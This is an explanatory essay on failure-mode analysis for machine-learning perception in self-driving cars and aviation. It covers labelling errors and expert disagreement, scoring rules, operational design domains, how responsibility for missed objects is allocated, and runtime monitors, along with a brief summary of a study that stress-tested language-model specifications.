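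The 2026 results also show that the direction of an error matters, as it did in the table of sign positions. Liao and colleagues tested a system that combines a car's lidar, a laser scanner, with roadside sensors at a junction. Adding the roadside sensors raised an ordinary score from 57.0 to 67.5. It raised a score that gives more weight to the side of each object nearest the car only from 55.1 to 55.8, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away. They also retrained a driving model with the same emphasis on the near side. The rate of collisions between its planned paths and recorded traffic fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while its NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5.

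How many errors contribute to a hazard depends heavily on the rule for counting them. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, scored each missed vehicle by the hardest braking that it would demand. For a vehicle moving at constant speed, the car must brake at

*a* = *v*²/(2(*R* − *vt*)),

where *v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres a second, a missed vehicle 30 metres ahead demands about 1.9 metres per second squared, and one 15 metres ahead about 4.2. They called anything from 4 upwards critical. For phantoms, they multiplied the average braking by the duration. One phantom that lasted 19 seconds never demanded hard braking, but it would have cost the car 7.2 metres a second in speed.

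Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below Kaul and colleagues' thresholds, which suggests that raw error counts greatly overstate the danger. But before scoring an error, they checked whether the two vehicles could collide at all. Their main check allowed for any acceleration or swerve within set limits over five seconds, and it found 2,946 critical misses on nuScenes across three systems. A stricter check, which projected each vehicle along a single path, found 47. The main check ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it flagged as critical lay off the self-driving car's path. The stricter one could overlook collisions that a later swerve would cause. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify that a system is safe.

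None of these experiments covers the stop sign, because they score objects that the car might hit. Missing a stop sign is dangerous because of the traffic on the other road. A weight for signs would have to reflect which road the sign applies to and what might be crossing, and the detector has only part of that information.

### A safety threshold is also a specification

Starting from hazards doesn't remove the need for a specification. Smith and colleagues want teams to derive the model's safety thresholds from limits on the whole system, or from "a specification of the safety envelope". They assume that such limits exist and don't cover how to find them. Ceccarelli and Montecchi likewise advise choosing their three limits from the requirements of the application. But a requirement such as "the car must stop before the line" describes the car, so a team must still translate it into limits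 for the detector before judging a single output. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little guidance on that step.

Smith and colleagues do not hold that only hazards matter either. They intend their modes for use "alongside, rather than as a replacement for FMEA", since some failures endanger nobody and some dangerous outputs are not failures. Harmless failures can still make a product useless. A detector that reported a stop sign in every frame would never miss one, but a car relying on it would hardly move. Ceccarelli and Montecchi therefore score reliability separately from safety, and an FMEA can include such a failure with a low severity score.

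A supplier can list the ways its detector goes wrong, but each carmaker has to work out which of those errors, and which correct outputs, contribute to a hazard in its own car. If the supplier sells the same detector to two carmakers, it misses the same signs in both cars. A missed sign may lead only to a slow approach in a car that has a map of junctions, but to a collision in a car that doesn't.

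## When people disagree about the right answer

Two carmakers that buy the same detector may judge a missed sign differently, but both assume that the sign was there. Nobody would dispute whether most frames contain a sign, but careful people disagree about some of them. The team has to find out why they disagree before it counts the detector's output as wrong.

Suppose five people label the signs in a frame and one of them draws no box. He may have overlooked a sign that he would mark if somebody pointed to it, so his label is a mistake. Or the sign may be part of a poster at a bus stop, or half covered by a branch, and the labelling instructions don't cover such cases. He sees what the others see, and the team can end the dispute by writing down whether to label them. Or the frame may show a red shape in fog, which he takes for an advertising board and the others take for a sign. The instructions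 are clear and nobody has been careless, but competent people disagree about what the shape is.

The same four-to-one vote among labellers can have different causes. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between labellers, lists under-specified instructions, insufficient training and a subjective task as possible reasons for low agreement. A team can correct a mistaken label or write a missing rule, but neither helps when labellers disagree about something ambiguous, such as a shape in fog.

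### Label errors and missing rules

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio for wrong labels. They used a trained model to flag the examples whose labels conflicted most strongly with its predictions. They showed flagged examples to five paid online workers, who could choose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

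The best known of the ten was ImageNet, in which each photograph has one of 1,000 class names. Researchers commonly test on its validation set of 50,000 photographs. The model flagged 5,440 of these, and the workers rejected the label on 2,916, or about 6%:

| What most of the five workers chose | Photographs |
|---|---|
| The model's label instead | 1,428 |
| Both labels | 597 |
| Neither label | 293 |
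| No majority for any option | 598 |

Only the first row, about half of the total, consists of plain mistakes. The second exists because, by convention, each photograph gets one name even if it shows several things. The cases in the last row could result from missing rules, real disagreement or careless workers, and the votes can't distinguish between these causes. Northcutt and colleagues also found that a correction could be wrong even when all five workers agreed on it.

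On the photographs with mistaken labels, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. They had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. If a stop-sign test set has the same labelling mistakes as the training set, a detector that copies those mistakes will score as correct.

Other researchers relabelled ImageNet more thoroughly. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected the original label and several models' first choices for each validation photograph, and asked people to judge these candidates together. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) started from scratch with seven annotators they had trained. They reported that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, but their counts reach that figure only if it includes the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

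Volkov and colleagues also found that 33.3% of the photographs had more than one valid label. Four earlier efforts had put that share between 11.0% and 21.6% for the same photographs. Volkov and colleagues attribute the gap to their first instruction, which was to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in and found objects a few dozen pixels across that they could recognise only from the surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The annotators were then told to label whatever stands out at first viewing. The share of ImageNet that counts as ambiguous therefore depends on the labelling convention.

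New questions kept coming up in the annotators' group chat, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face, even though Volkov and colleagues had studied the data set's problems and expected to write reliable guidelines in advance. The researchers gave objects extra tags instead of ruling on each question, using "rendition" for toys and drawings and "reflection" for images in mirrors and water. A team labelling road scenes could do the same for a sign on a poster or in a shop window, and decide later whether the car should stop for it. Because the tag keeps the facts separate from the decision, the team could change the rule without looking at the photographs again.

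The new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. The score of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, hardly changed, going from 91.33% to 91.38%. Part of EVA-02's apparent lead came from matching the way ImageNet was labeled. The new scoring is also lenient, because when a photograph has several valid labels, any of them counts as correct.

Label errors can have their own FMEA worksheet, with the labelling process as the item under analysis. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) sorted labelling errors in automotive perception into 18 types and showed the list to practitioners, who rated inconsistent annotation, systematic mislabelling and omitted edge cases as high-risk. One practitioner, at a carmaker, thought the list could serve as a "failure-mode catalogue", and the researchers plan to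 add severity and frequency scores like those of an FMEA. This approach suits mistaken labels and missing rules, which somebody can fix, but it has no obvious place for disagreement between two experts who have both done their job properly.

### Experts who disagree

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied disagreement among experts in dermatology. It separated annotation uncertainty, which better training, better tools or more labellers would reduce, from inherent uncertainty, which remains because a photograph doesn't hold enough information. A doctor labelling photographs can't ask questions or order a test, as a doctor in a clinic could.

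Stutz and colleagues used data in which several dermatologists looked at three photographs of each case and ranked the most likely of 419 skin conditions. Earlier evaluations had merged these rankings into one diagnosis per case and scored models against it. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities for each case, all compatible with the rankings, and checked how often the same condition came first. In at least a quarter of cases, the top condition was clearly unstable. A classifier's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws.

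Merging several doctors' diagnoses into one reference answer can hide their disagreement. In one case, six dermatologists ranked the possible diagnoses for a single growth. The two leading candidates were hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, which five of the six listed somewhere. One classifier's three best guesses included hemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. If the reference answer is hemangioma, both classifiers are right. But the first classifier's guesses contained the leading condition in only 70% of the draws from one statistical model and 52% of the draws from the other.

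These results depend on how much the analyst trusts the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues could not estimate that number, so they tried different values. They also acknowledged that their method can't reliably tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Disagreement is less common in easier tasks. In a set of 10,000 small photographs of things like cats and lorries, each with about 50 human labels, only 178 fell below 99% certainty.

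Radiologists score lower against a majority answer when the experts who set it disagreed. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists each marked nine conditions as present or absent on every X-ray, and the majority answer was the reference. Three other radiologists who read the same X-rays had an average accuracy of about 95% where the five had been unanimous and 63% where they had split 3 to 2. Elangovan and colleagues explain this by comparing an expert's answer to the toss of a weighted coin. If three in five experts give an answer, another expert will give it with a probability of about 0.6, so no expert can be expected to score much above 60% on such cases.

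A test set full of disputed cases can also make a weak model look almost as good as doctors. For tubes and other support devices, the three radiologists were right on 98% of unanimous X-rays and the model Gemini 3 on 72%. On split X-rays, the gap shrank from 26 percentage points to 5.

A 3–2 split could still come from carelessness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) studied how people judge whether one sentence follows from another. It found that individual labellers had consistent leanings, which would not happen if disagreement were random or came only from difficult sentences. These leanings explained the disagreement better than the difficulty of the sentences did. This is a single case study on language, and a labeller with consistent leanings may have misunderstood the instructions.

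Evidence from images is more mixed. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that both neural networks and dermatologists consistently got wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between dermatologists was 0.275 on these images and 0.456 on ordinary ones. Poor image quality explained part of the difficulty. Similarly, a better lens on a road camera might settle some disputes that more labellers would not.

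### One test, four error rates

Suppose a team tests the stop-sign detector on 1,000 images, and five people have decided for each one whether it shows a stop sign. They agree on 900 images and split 3 to 2 on the other 100. The detector is wrong on 10 of the 900, and on the split images it sides with the minority 45 times. The team's limit is 2%. Its error rate depends on how it treats the split images, as does its comparison with a second detector that is wrong on 20 of the 900 and sides with the minority 30 times:

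| Rule for the reference answer | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Any labeller's answer counts as right | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Drop the split images | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| The answer of one labeller chosen at random | 5.9% | 6.6% |

The first detector passes under two rules and fails under two. The last figure comes from adding up expected errors. A randomly chosen labeller disagrees with the detector 40% of the time on the 55 split images where it sides with the majority, and 60% of the time on the other 45. That gives 22 and 27 expected errors, which with the 10 errors on unanimous images make 59.

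No detector could meet the limit under the random-labeller rule. Even a detector that always gave the majority answer would disagree with 40 of the 100 random answers on the split images, for an overall error rate of 4%. A careful sixth person, scored against the majority, would also have an error rate of at least about 4%, which matters to a team that requires the detector to match a competent driver.

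The rule that accepts any labeller's answer has the opposite flaw, because it can never count the detector wrong on a split image, where labellers gave both of the two possible answers. The detector could toss a coin on all 100 split images and still score 1.0%. It sided with the minority on 45 of them, which is close to what a coin would do. Dropping the split images also hides this near-chance performance.

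The second detector looks better than the first under the majority rule and worse under the other three. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) reports that in medical data, accounting for disagreement often changes which model scores best. The choice of rule also affects the occurrence score on a worksheet. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues used, anything above 5% gets a 10, so the first detector would get a 10 under the majority rule and a lower score if the team dropped the split images, even though its behaviour would be the same.

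### Models with a written document

Some language models have something closer to a specification than the detector does. Their developers write a document, often called a constitution or model specification, that describes how the model should answer, and use it in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how fully such a document determines how the model should answer.

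Researchers sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and had language models write user requests that forced a choice between the values in each pair. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 requests, and the models diverged widely on over 70,000.

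That divergence alone is weak evidence of unclear documents, because the four companies don't share one. The five OpenAI models in the study do, and OpenAI had published it. Three graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (itself one of the five OpenAI models), judged the five models' answers against the document by majority vote. They flagged all five answers on 0.7% of the requests where the models answered alike, and on 9.7% of those where the answers differed most. If five very different answers all seem to break the document, the problem is likely in the document. In some cases it contradicts itself. It tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm, and for certain requests no answer can do both.

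The graders also disagreed with one another. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as the dermatologists' score does, was 0.42. The pairwise figures imply that all three agreed on about 58% of answers and split 2 to 1 on the other 42%, which is over four times the share of split images in the stop-sign example.

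In one dispute, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote a detailed one. o3 passed it because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it as inaccurate because it left out established science. Adding a sentence on omissions to the document could settle this. Another case in the study, about charging people in richer regions more, would be harder to settle because reasonable people disagree about fairness, and so about what an "objective point of view" would be.

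Zhang and colleagues checked the disputed gradings and concluded that most came from different readings of the document, not from oversights. But all the graders were language models, and the study does not measure how well people would have agreed. The requests were also designed to be difficult, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The study does support the claim that a written document moves the disagreement to how graders read it. A team whose table has the row "answer breaks the document" still has to choose a grader before it can enter an occurrence score.

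### Majority, adjudication, distribution or abstention

The usual solution is to take the majority's answer as the reference for each image. The team can then count departures from it without changing the FMEA row. But a close majority depends on who was on the panel. If 60% of all competent labellers would see a sign in an image, a random panel of five will vote against the sign about 32% of the time. The count then mixes the detector's errors with the effects of chance in choosing the panel. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. The first detector would then have two rates, 1.1% on unanimous images and 45% on split ones, and the team could give each its own occurrence score.

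Majority voting also doesn't account for which error is worse. For the missed-sign row, a cautious team could count a sign as present if even one labeller saw it. The detector would score worse, but missing the sign behind the branch would count as a failure even though only one labeller noticed it.

Adjudication means that a senior expert decides the disputed cases. It works well for disputes about convention, provided that the expert writes each decision down as a rule and applies it everywhere. Volkov and colleagues kept a shared table of class definitions for this purpose, though they warned that a wrong definition would spread to every image in its class. Each ruling adds to the missing specification, and the team has to rescore the row when a ruling changes. When the dispute goes beyond convention, the expert has no special access to the truth. Elangovan and colleagues argue that an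 adjudicator's answer is one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen otherwise. In these cases, adjudication makes the row look more certain without adding evidence.

A third option is to keep all the votes and score the model against their distribution. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, argues for this because scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict, and a forced yes or no discards that information. If three of five people see a sign in an image, the ideal detector would report a 60% chance of a sign. One that reported 90% would get a penalty of (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09, under the Brier score, which averages such squared differences. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses the majority vote where people agree and the distribution where they don't.

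The strongest objection is that scoring a model against the distribution of votes counts careless votes as opinions. If two of the five labellers simply missed the sign, the detector should be confident that the sign is there, but the score penalises that confidence. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, found that existing scores of this type don't separate careless votes from real disagreement. It proposes checking whether a model's errors fall on votes that were unusual for the labeller who cast them, since those are the most likely to be mistakes. This requires many votes from each labeller.

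Scoring the model against the distribution of labels also changes what the row can record. When labellers disagree about an image, no single output is wrong, so the failure mode has to be something like "confidence differs too much from the labellers' split", which can only be detected over many images. The braking program must still turn a 60% chance of a sign into a decision to brake or not.

The detector could instead abstain, by reporting that it is unsure or by returning every plausible answer. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) builds such sets of answers from the full range of expert opinions instead of a single voted label. In the example, a detector that abstained on all 100 split images would have an error rate of 1.1% on the rest but would give no answer on one image in ten.

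A car on the road will meet the difficult cases that can be dropped from a test set, and it has to do something when its detector abstains. The detector also has to recognise the images on which people would disagree. Developers usually adjust a model's confidence to match voted labels, which hide disagreement. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested this approach on skin images with simulated dermatologist labels. A standard adjustment left one network's confidence wrong by 18.7 percentage points on average, and a method designed for ambiguous labels cut that to 9.3. For a second network, the same method reduced the error only from 17.0 to 15.5.

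Letting the model abstain adds rows to the worksheet. One is "gives no answer", whose severity may be low if the car slows down and high if it carries on. Another is "answers when it should have abstained". The team can score that row only if it has kept every labeller's vote, because the majority label is the same whether the panel split 3 to 2 or was unanimous.

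## When the input lies outside the intended domain

Sometimes people agree about what a frame shows but disagree about whether the model had to handle it. Suppose the car with the stop-sign detector also has a learned model that finds objects in the road so that the car can brake for them. Its training photographs show people, vehicles, dogs and deer. One evening a wild boar walks into the road, the model reports nothing, and the car hits it. Whether the model failed depends partly on whether it was meant to detect boars.

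### Conditions and data

Engineers define a model's job by stating its intended domain, the set of conditions and inputs it has to handle. Carmakers call this the operational design domain and usually write it for the whole car. EASA, the European aviation regulator, uses that term only for the learned component and calls the whole system's domain the operational domain.

One approach is to list external conditions, as Hawkins did with his levels of rain, fog and glare. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, did this for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a highway. They arranged the conditions in a tree and marked each one as fixed (by regulation, for example), variable (like the weather) or relevant to the model's behaviour. They then defined "partial operational domains", each covering one driving scenario,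 so that engineers could write requirements for one scenario at a time.

Engineers can also describe the data, by stating what values the model will receive, how often each value occurs and which sensor produces it. A team at the German Aerospace Center combined the two approaches in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. The work belongs to a series that includes *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), which also puts the definition of the domain at the centre of EASA's learning assurance. The team adapted a table from a road-vehicle standard, ISO 34503. Each row names an attribute, includes or excludes it, and gives its permitted values. For the learned component, the team added columns for the distribution of the data and its source. A table for the boar-missing model might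 contain these rows, with invented values:

| Group | Attribute | Qualifier | Value | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Include | Urban and rural roads | Not yet known | Map |
| Environment | Rain | Include | 0 to 10 mm an hour | Not yet known | Rain sensor |
| Environment | Falling snow | Exclude | Any | – | Camera |
| Moving objects | Speed of own car | Include | 0 to 25 m/s | Not yet known | Wheel sensors |

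Under an excluded condition, either nobody may operate the system or it must switch off. Engineers assume that any attribute missing from the table, such as animals, does not affect the system, and they must check that assumption later.

The team tried the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress very large tables of advice to pilots. They filled in the distribution column only for attributes with a single fixed value, because the other distributions depend on data that developers have not yet collected. This is awkward because engineers are supposed to use the domain to judge whether the data are representative, and if they copy the distributions from the data, the data will always appear to match.

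Some of the fixed values are odd too. The team set the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds, following earlier research, and the satellite positioning error to zero. Read literally, these rows put every flight with a human pilot outside the domain.

### Inside every listed limit

Whether an input is inside the intended domain can depend on how many attributes define that domain. The MLEAP consortium had defined a domain with six attributes for the same kind of collision-avoidance system. The German team's table has about three times as many, including the type of aircraft, which must be an airplane. A helicopter is therefore outside the German domain but could be inside MLEAP's, even if it flies the same path at the same speed as an airplane. The German team argue that MLEAP's list is insufficient because it leaves out attributes that can change which advice is best.

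A longer list still leaves gaps. The team acknowledge that their format can't express a limit on one attribute that depends on another. If the table accepts light rain, darkness and a speed of 25 metres a second separately, it also accepts all three together, even if nobody has considered the combination. Some attributes also can't be measured directly. A camera image shows the weather only indirectly, so the car may fail to identify which row applies.

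The boar case meets every condition in the invented table, because the car was on a rural road in light rain at a permitted speed, yet the frame was unlike anything in the training set. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) makes the general point that engineers would like to design a component from a clear input domain but often can't reduce a complex environment to one.

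Comparing the frame with the training data does not settle whether it belongs to the domain either, because "unlike" has no natural boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small test photographs in steps and measured how often a network still named the object correctly. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightening factor rose to 2, 3 and 4, with no step marking where the photographs left the domain. They also cite earlier work showing that new images almost never lie between the training images in the mathematical sense, so the network must extrapolate even on ordinary test photographs. By that standard, only the training images are certain to be inside the domain.

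### Who answers for the missed boar

A team filling in an FMEA can allocate the miss in four ways, and each gives the work to different people:

| Allocation | Possible worksheet entry | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed | Model: "does not report an animal in the road" | Model developers, who add boars to the data and retrain |
| The monitor failed | Monitor: "accepts an output it should have rejected" | Engineers who design the monitor and the fallback |
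| The specification was insufficient | Cause: "data requirements omit boars" | Whoever wrote the domain and data requirements |
| The system was outside its limits | Whole car: "automation stays on where it should be off" | Carmaker, and the driver or operator |

If a car hits a boar and its training data included no boars, one can blame the model because the car was supposed to avoid objects in its path. A requirement written for any technology would not have made an exception for boars. The developers can reply that nobody asked them to collect data on boars. Retraining on boars is sensible, but if the team does nothing else, the car may hit the next unfamiliar animal.

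The third allocation is closest to ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, as UL, a safety certification company, explains it in *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In UL's example, which is almost the same as this one, a training set lacks some class of animal because of an insufficient specification, and the model misses or misclassifies that animal on the road. The animal's presence is the triggering condition, and it may reveal a specification insufficiency that contributes to a collision. ISO/PAS 8800 also recognises performance limitations as a kind of functional insufficiency. If the data requirements had listed boars and the developers had supplied thousands of photographs of them, the same miss would look more like a performance limitation.

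Under this allocation, the team must ask what else the requirements omit. The question matters because, according to Shahbeigi and colleagues, a gap in the data can produce a failure that recurs whenever the same kind of input appears, and a statistical guarantee is not enough to deal with it. They want developers to eliminate such failures before release. If a failure in validation is reproducible, they want developers to drop their earlier assumptions and repeat the safety process.

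The fourth allocation depends on an enforceable limit. Excluding boars would achieve little, because the car would have to recognise a boar to detect that it had left its domain. The carmaker could exclude unfenced rural roads instead, since a map shows where they are. Even then, more safety work would remain. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe SACE, a companion to AMLAS for building the safety case for a whole autonomous system, which has a separate stage for keeping the system safe outside its defined context.

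The invented table supports the third allocation. It includes rural roads, so the car was allowed to be there, but it omits animals, so the team had wrongly assumed that animals made no difference. The four entries don't exclude one another, though. The model's row can record the miss, with the omitted requirement as its cause, while the monitor has its own row.

Each party may leave a miss outside the intended domain to another, so that nobody records it. Suppose a fleet misses 50 animals in a year, and 40 of them belong to species that the training set lacked. A supplier that counts only misses inside its stated domain bases its occurrence score on 10. The other 40 appear on no worksheet unless the carmaker has a row for them. Somebody also has to send recordings of the misses back to the developers. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) proposes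 a development process with a loop for this purpose, in which engineers re-evaluate the learned component using information from operation.

### Charging the preceding function

FMEA teams commonly avoid such disputes by recording a wrong input as a failure of the function that delivered it. They analyse each item assuming its inputs are good. If a pump's motor receives the wrong voltage, the pump moves too little water, but the entry that needs attention is the one for the power supply. This convention keeps teams from counting one fault several times and assigns the repair to the people who can make it.

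Many failures of a learned model can also be attributed to the component that supplied the input. If a cracked lens blurs the frame or a loose connector drops half the pixels, the team attributes the failure to the camera. Glare is harder because a working camera records a washed-out frame when it points at the sun. The team can attribute that failure to the camera only if the frame violates a requirement, such as having no more than 5% of its pixels fully white.

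The convention does not work for the boar. The lens was clean, the exposure was right and every pixel arrived, so the camera worked correctly, as did the software that resizes the frame. No earlier function delivered anything wrong, so the team has nothing to blame. UL's *Safe and Secure Autonomy* uses the phrase "misbehaviors without fault" for such cases.

The convention can apply again if the team makes some earlier function responsible for ensuring that inputs are familiar, as well as for picture quality. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this by requiring the pre-processing, or more generally the system's architecture, to ensure that a learned component receives only inputs that are inside its domain and consistent with the distribution its developers considered. Letting a picture of a boar reach the model then counts as a failure of the architecture.

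*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) divides the duty more finely. It distinguishes the trained model from the component, which also includes the software that prepares the model's input. Engineers then have three cases to handle:

- Some inputs are in the data, but the model is known to do badly on them. Engineers can detect these inputs and switch to a backup, filter them out, or replace their values.
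- Some inputs are outside the model's domain but inside the component's. The component must accept and process them without passing them to the model. Its pre-processing can filter them, or the surrounding subsystem can route them to another function.
- Some inputs are outside the component's domain too, and would make it malfunction. The subsystem must keep them away from the component.

This division of labour is workable for a voltage or an altitude, because a simple check can compare a number with its limits. A frame containing a boar passes every such check. Rejecting it requires a function that detects unfamiliar pictures, and engineers usually fit that function to the same training data. They can now attribute the miss to a preceding function, but they have no specification of what that function should reject.

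### What a monitor should reject

A monitor is a component that runs beside a model and rejects inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe. Many researchers have designed monitors to recognise inputs from outside the training distribution, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Guérin and colleagues argued that a monitor should catch the model's errors, and that an input's unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for error.

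A model's scope can be defined as the set of inputs on which it is correct. For a model *f* and a reference answer *g*(*x*), these are the inputs for which *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*), or everything outside the set *W* of wrong frames. An ideal monitor accepts inputs in the scope and rejects the rest. An ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs, by contrast, rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, which makes the system less available, and accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, which makes the system less safe.

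A stop-sign detector can succeed on an unfamiliar frame and fail on a familiar one. If a boar stands beside a clearly visible stop sign, the detector may still find the sign, and rejecting the frame as unfamiliar would discard a correct detection. If the detector misses an ordinary sign in ordinary conditions, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs will not flag the frame.

Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took three sets of small photographs as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Of those nine, three contained objects from classes the network was not trained on, three contained the original test photographs after brightening, blurring or coarsening, and three contained photographs altered by an attack designed to make the network misclassify them. They used two network designs, which gave 54 scenarios.

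One study simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using the known source of each image, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. The detector did best on unknown classes, but even then the median share of errors caught was below 93%, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of them. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers. It rejected no correct answers on unknown classes, because the network can't be right about those.

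The 7% depends on the mix of images, and a car would meet a very different mix. Let *u* be the share of unfamiliar images, and suppose that the network is wrong on all of them and on a share *e* of the familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images then catches this share of the errors:

*u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*e*)

Suppose *e* is 6.3%, the network's error rate in the brightening example. The detector then catches 94% of errors if familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common, but only 1.6% if one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. On a road where most frames are ordinary, most errors may occur on ordinary frames. Errors on unfamiliar frames still matter, because an error involving a boar in the road may be more dangerous than a typical one.

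The second experiment compared six real monitors. Four used the network's output scores, for example by rejecting an image when the highest class probability was low. The other two used values from the network's last internal layer. One of these, Outside-the-Box, records the range of values that training images produce there and rejects any image whose values fall outside it. Guérin and colleagues ranked the monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar images and then by how well they caught errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious monitor when the task was to catch errors, but not when it was to recognise unfamiliar images. A team that needs to catch errors could therefore pick the wrong monitor if it relied on published scores for unfamiliar images.

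One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training photographs, so a monitor fitted to all of them learns to accept some errors. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified photographs out of the monitor's training, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%. About 68% of its rejections were justified either way. On the worksheet scale that Mercolli and colleagues used, a detection score of 10 means that more than 20% of failures go unnoticed. If the monitor also caught 77% of errors on the road, 23% would go unnoticed, and the model's row on the worksheet would still score 10.

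Later work has adopted the error-based definition. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set the threshold at which a monitor rejects an input, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whatever distribution the input comes from. The threshold matters because Guérin and colleagues, in their comparison, gave five of their six monitors the best possible one, which a carmaker could not know in advance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, also treats the error-based view as a refinement of the older one. It loosens the definition of scope from inputs on which the model is correct to those on which it is "acceptably accurate". That suits estimates of a runway's position better than requiring an exact match, but someone has to decide how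 much error is acceptable.

The error-based definition is the better target for an FMEA because it describes what the monitor has to do for the car. It is less precise than Guérin and colleagues suggest, because they assume that every input has a true answer, and there may be no answer that everyone accepts for a shape in fog. The definition also provides a way to score monitors but doesn't explain how to build one. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a stop sign?", a monitor that could identify exactly when the detector was wrong would also provide the right answer, and the car wouldn't need the detector. A useful monitor probably needs information that the model lacks, such as a map or a second sensor.

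The car must also do something when the monitor rejects a frame. In the lane-keeping case, Shahbeigi and colleagues let the software extrapolate the lane markings from earlier frames for at most 0.94 seconds, or 29 metres at their speed of 31 metres a second. This would be long enough to cover a few rejected frames but not a mile of unfamiliar road. The monitor therefore also needs a row for "rejects correct outputs", with a severity that depends on what the car does next.

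### Reliability and robustness

In *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025) attribute a model's failure to a lack of either reliability or robustness. They argue that this division by cause makes it possible to define formally why models fail and to connect the definitions to engineering practice.

The engineering meaning of reliability suggests how a team could use the distinction. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required for a given time "under given conditions". A model trained on thousands of deer in daylight falls short under the given conditions if it misses another one. If it misses a boar, the conditions have changed, and the problem is one of robustness.

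Writers disagree on how to separate reliability from robustness. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) counts robustness to a changed distribution as one of five properties that make up reliability, alongside accuracy on familiar data. For Shahbeigi and colleagues, performance requirements cover expected conditions, and robustness requirements keep the model safe as conditions vary *within* the intended domain. Suppose the domain includes low sun but the training set has few examples of it. A missed sign is then a lack of reliability if "given conditions" means the domain, and a lack of robustness if it means the training data. A team that uses these terms on a worksheet should state which conditions it means.

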